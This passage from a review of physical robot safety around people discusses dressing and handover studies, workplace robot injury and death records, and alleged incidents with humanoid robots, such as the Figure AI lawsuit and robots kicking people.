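Research on robot-assisted dressing comes closest to safe exploration with real people, because the robot has to learn from them how hard a garment pulls on the body.

*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) uses a network to predict the force of each proposed movement, so that the robot can reject movements above a set limit. The training data came from a robot arm that dressed 11 people 24 times each while a wrist sensor measured the force. The robot could not yet reliably predict how hard it would pull. To limit the risk, the researchers used only methods designed either to complete the dressing or to keep the force low, which they considered safer than random movements. One of these methods, "Vision with Random Action", apparently still included some randomness. The researchers then tested the system on ten new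 people.

Hao and colleagues used a similar process to improve their own dressing policy. In their first round, eight people each wore three garments and made eight different arm movements. The researchers wanted the policy to handle uncooperative movements too, such as scratching an itch. When a robot learns from recordings, researchers can test each new policy before it touches a person, which they couldn't do if the robot updated itself during the trial.

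The people in that first round were between 21 and 29 years old. Dressing robots are meant for people with limited mobility, who may find it harder to pull an arm away when a sleeve catches. The robot estimates force from the torques in its joints. Because these estimates are noisy, the policy receives a moving average, which can understate a short, sharp tug.

### Whether people feel safe

In *Intent-Handover* (2025), 30 people received objects from several versions of the same robot and rated how safe they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The full version scored 6.1. When the researchers switched off the function that keeps the gripper away from the person's hand, the score fell to 4.7.

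The participants clearly preferred the version with collision avoidance. But they still gave a rating of 4.7, above the middle of the scale, to a robot whose grasp could bring the gripper into contact with their hand. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe. Ratings still matter because people who feel unsafe may refuse to use a robot or jerk their hand away from it.

People can also feel less safe with a robot that is better at its job. In the 2023 handover study, most participants preferred the timing of the new policy to that of an older one. But on average, participants agreed less with the statement "I felt safe while the robot was moving" for the new policy (3.2, compared with 4.0 for the older one) and agreed more that the robot was likely to pinch their hand (2.7, compared with 2.0). The older policy tended to grasp objects at the point closest to the robot,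 which kept it away from the person's hand. Several people felt that the new policy pushed too hard. With only six participants, one or two people could account for much of the difference.

These ratings come from short sessions, so they don't show how people behave once they are used to a robot. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), 20 students and staff with an average age of 26 exchanged objects with a robot during a craft task. The study excluded anyone who had taken part in the research group's earlier experiments. This made the comparison between methods cleaner, but it means the study can't show whether people become careless with experience.

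### Injuries and deaths at work

Accident records cover far more people and hours than any trial. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of robot-related injury claims so far. The researchers searched the state's insurance records for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches and confirmed 1,076 robot-related claims.

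Most injuries were minor. In 85% of claims, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. The remaining 15% accounted for 91% of the costs, and six cases of permanent total disability made up about half. These were the main causes:

| What happened | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| An object or piece of equipment struck the worker | 28% |
| Overexertion, such as lifting parts, and other strain | 21% |
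| The worker bumped into an object or piece of equipment | 15% |
| Equipment or objects trapped or squeezed the worker | 13% |
| Fall, slip or trip | 11% |

Better collision avoidance could prevent only some of these injuries. It would not protect a worker who strains their back while loading a robot, and in at least 19% of claims the robot had no power at the time.

According to Suresh and colleagues, 76% of the claims involved collaborative robots, but many of these machines were probably ordinary industrial arms that someone had to work close to. The reviewers classified the robots from accident descriptions of one to three sentences, and they counted applications such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. The data also start 15 years before ISO/TS 15066 appeared. The figure is therefore not evidence that robots designed to work beside people are especially dangerous.

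The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. They couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all companies. Claims could also have fallen because fewer people worked near robots. The total is an undercount because the insurance doesn't cover most of the largest employers and some injured workers never file a claim.

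These records can't be compared with a dangerous failure rate because they don't include hours of exposure. Suppose Ohio had 10,000 robots that each ran for 4,000 hours a year. The average of 54 claims a year would then be 1.4 per million robot hours. If someone was within reach of the robots for only a tenth of that time, the rate would be 14 per million hours of shared work. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they could easily change the result by another factor of ten.

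#### Severe injuries

US employers under federal safety rules must report injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) counts 9,034 such reports for 2024, from a system that covers about half of US workers. Very few reports involve robots. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year.

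Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mainly led to finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly led to broken legs and feet. The study concludes that collision avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities. Simple body models, such as the seven-capsule one, leave these parts out.

#### Deaths

Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), counted 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports that the robot struck the worker in 78% of cases, often during maintenance, and that 83% of the robots were stationary.

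Maintenance is very different from the shared tasks studied in robot learning research. Someone may be inside the robot's cage, close to the arm, with some safeguards switched off. A policy that has learned to keep its distance doesn't help if the person has to touch the robot to repair it, so reliable ways to cut the power and keep it off are more important.

Investigators often recommend similarly practical measures. Washington State examined two workplace accidents, one fatal, and published safety advice on laser-guided forklifts and demolition robots. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* lists measures such as radio tags that warn when a worker is too close to the machine, training in handling power cables, and a second person to watch the work area.

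#### Which accidents involved learned control

The official records show how robots injure people, but not whether learning makes injuries more or less likely. Suresh and colleagues noted whether each robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but not how its controller worked. Many of the accidents also happened before learned controllers were common outside laboratories.

Robot accidents are difficult to identify in injury records. Claims Journal (2019) quoted NIOSH as saying that there were no standard codes for robot-related injuries. Researchers therefore have to search by keyword, which also turns up irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include a worker who died in February 2024 when a robot arm crushed their chest, but also one who died of natural causes in April 2023. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* calls for more detailed reporting,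 as do Suresh and colleagues. Reports could start by including the robot's model number, but for learning robots, investigators would also need to know which version of the policy was running.

### Incidents with humanoid robots

Reports about humanoid robots are more recent, but independent investigators have examined few of their claims. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

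Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports Gruendel's allegations that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that one malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 mm deep into a steel refrigerator door. The law firm DDG, summarising the complaint, adds that the robot allegedly just missed an employee. Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Even if the incident happened as described, these accounts don't establish whether a learned policy, a hardware fault or something else caused it.

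Videos show two incidents from 2026. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a demonstration in China in which a humanoid robot kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which then moved towards him and made several kicking movements until employees stepped in.

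Neither video shows who or what was controlling the robot, so neither case is evidence that a robot learned to attack people. Adevărul notes that the movements in Saratov could have come from a programmed routine, from sensors that respond to touch, or from a remote operator. If a remote control is the only way to stop a robot, the robot can disable its own emergency stop by knocking the remote away, as the Chinese incident illustrates.

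Compensation claims and severe injury reports record only injuries, so they would omit both the developer's lucky escape and the alleged incident with the refrigerator. According to DDG, the complaint also accuses Figure AI of having no formal system for tracking such near misses. A basic system would be easy to build for robots that already track people. The robot could record its smallest distance from a person in every task, as in the cup trial, and every time its safety shield braked. Engineers could then use thousands of hours of ordinary work to check whether a new policy comes closer to people than the old one, before it injures anyone.
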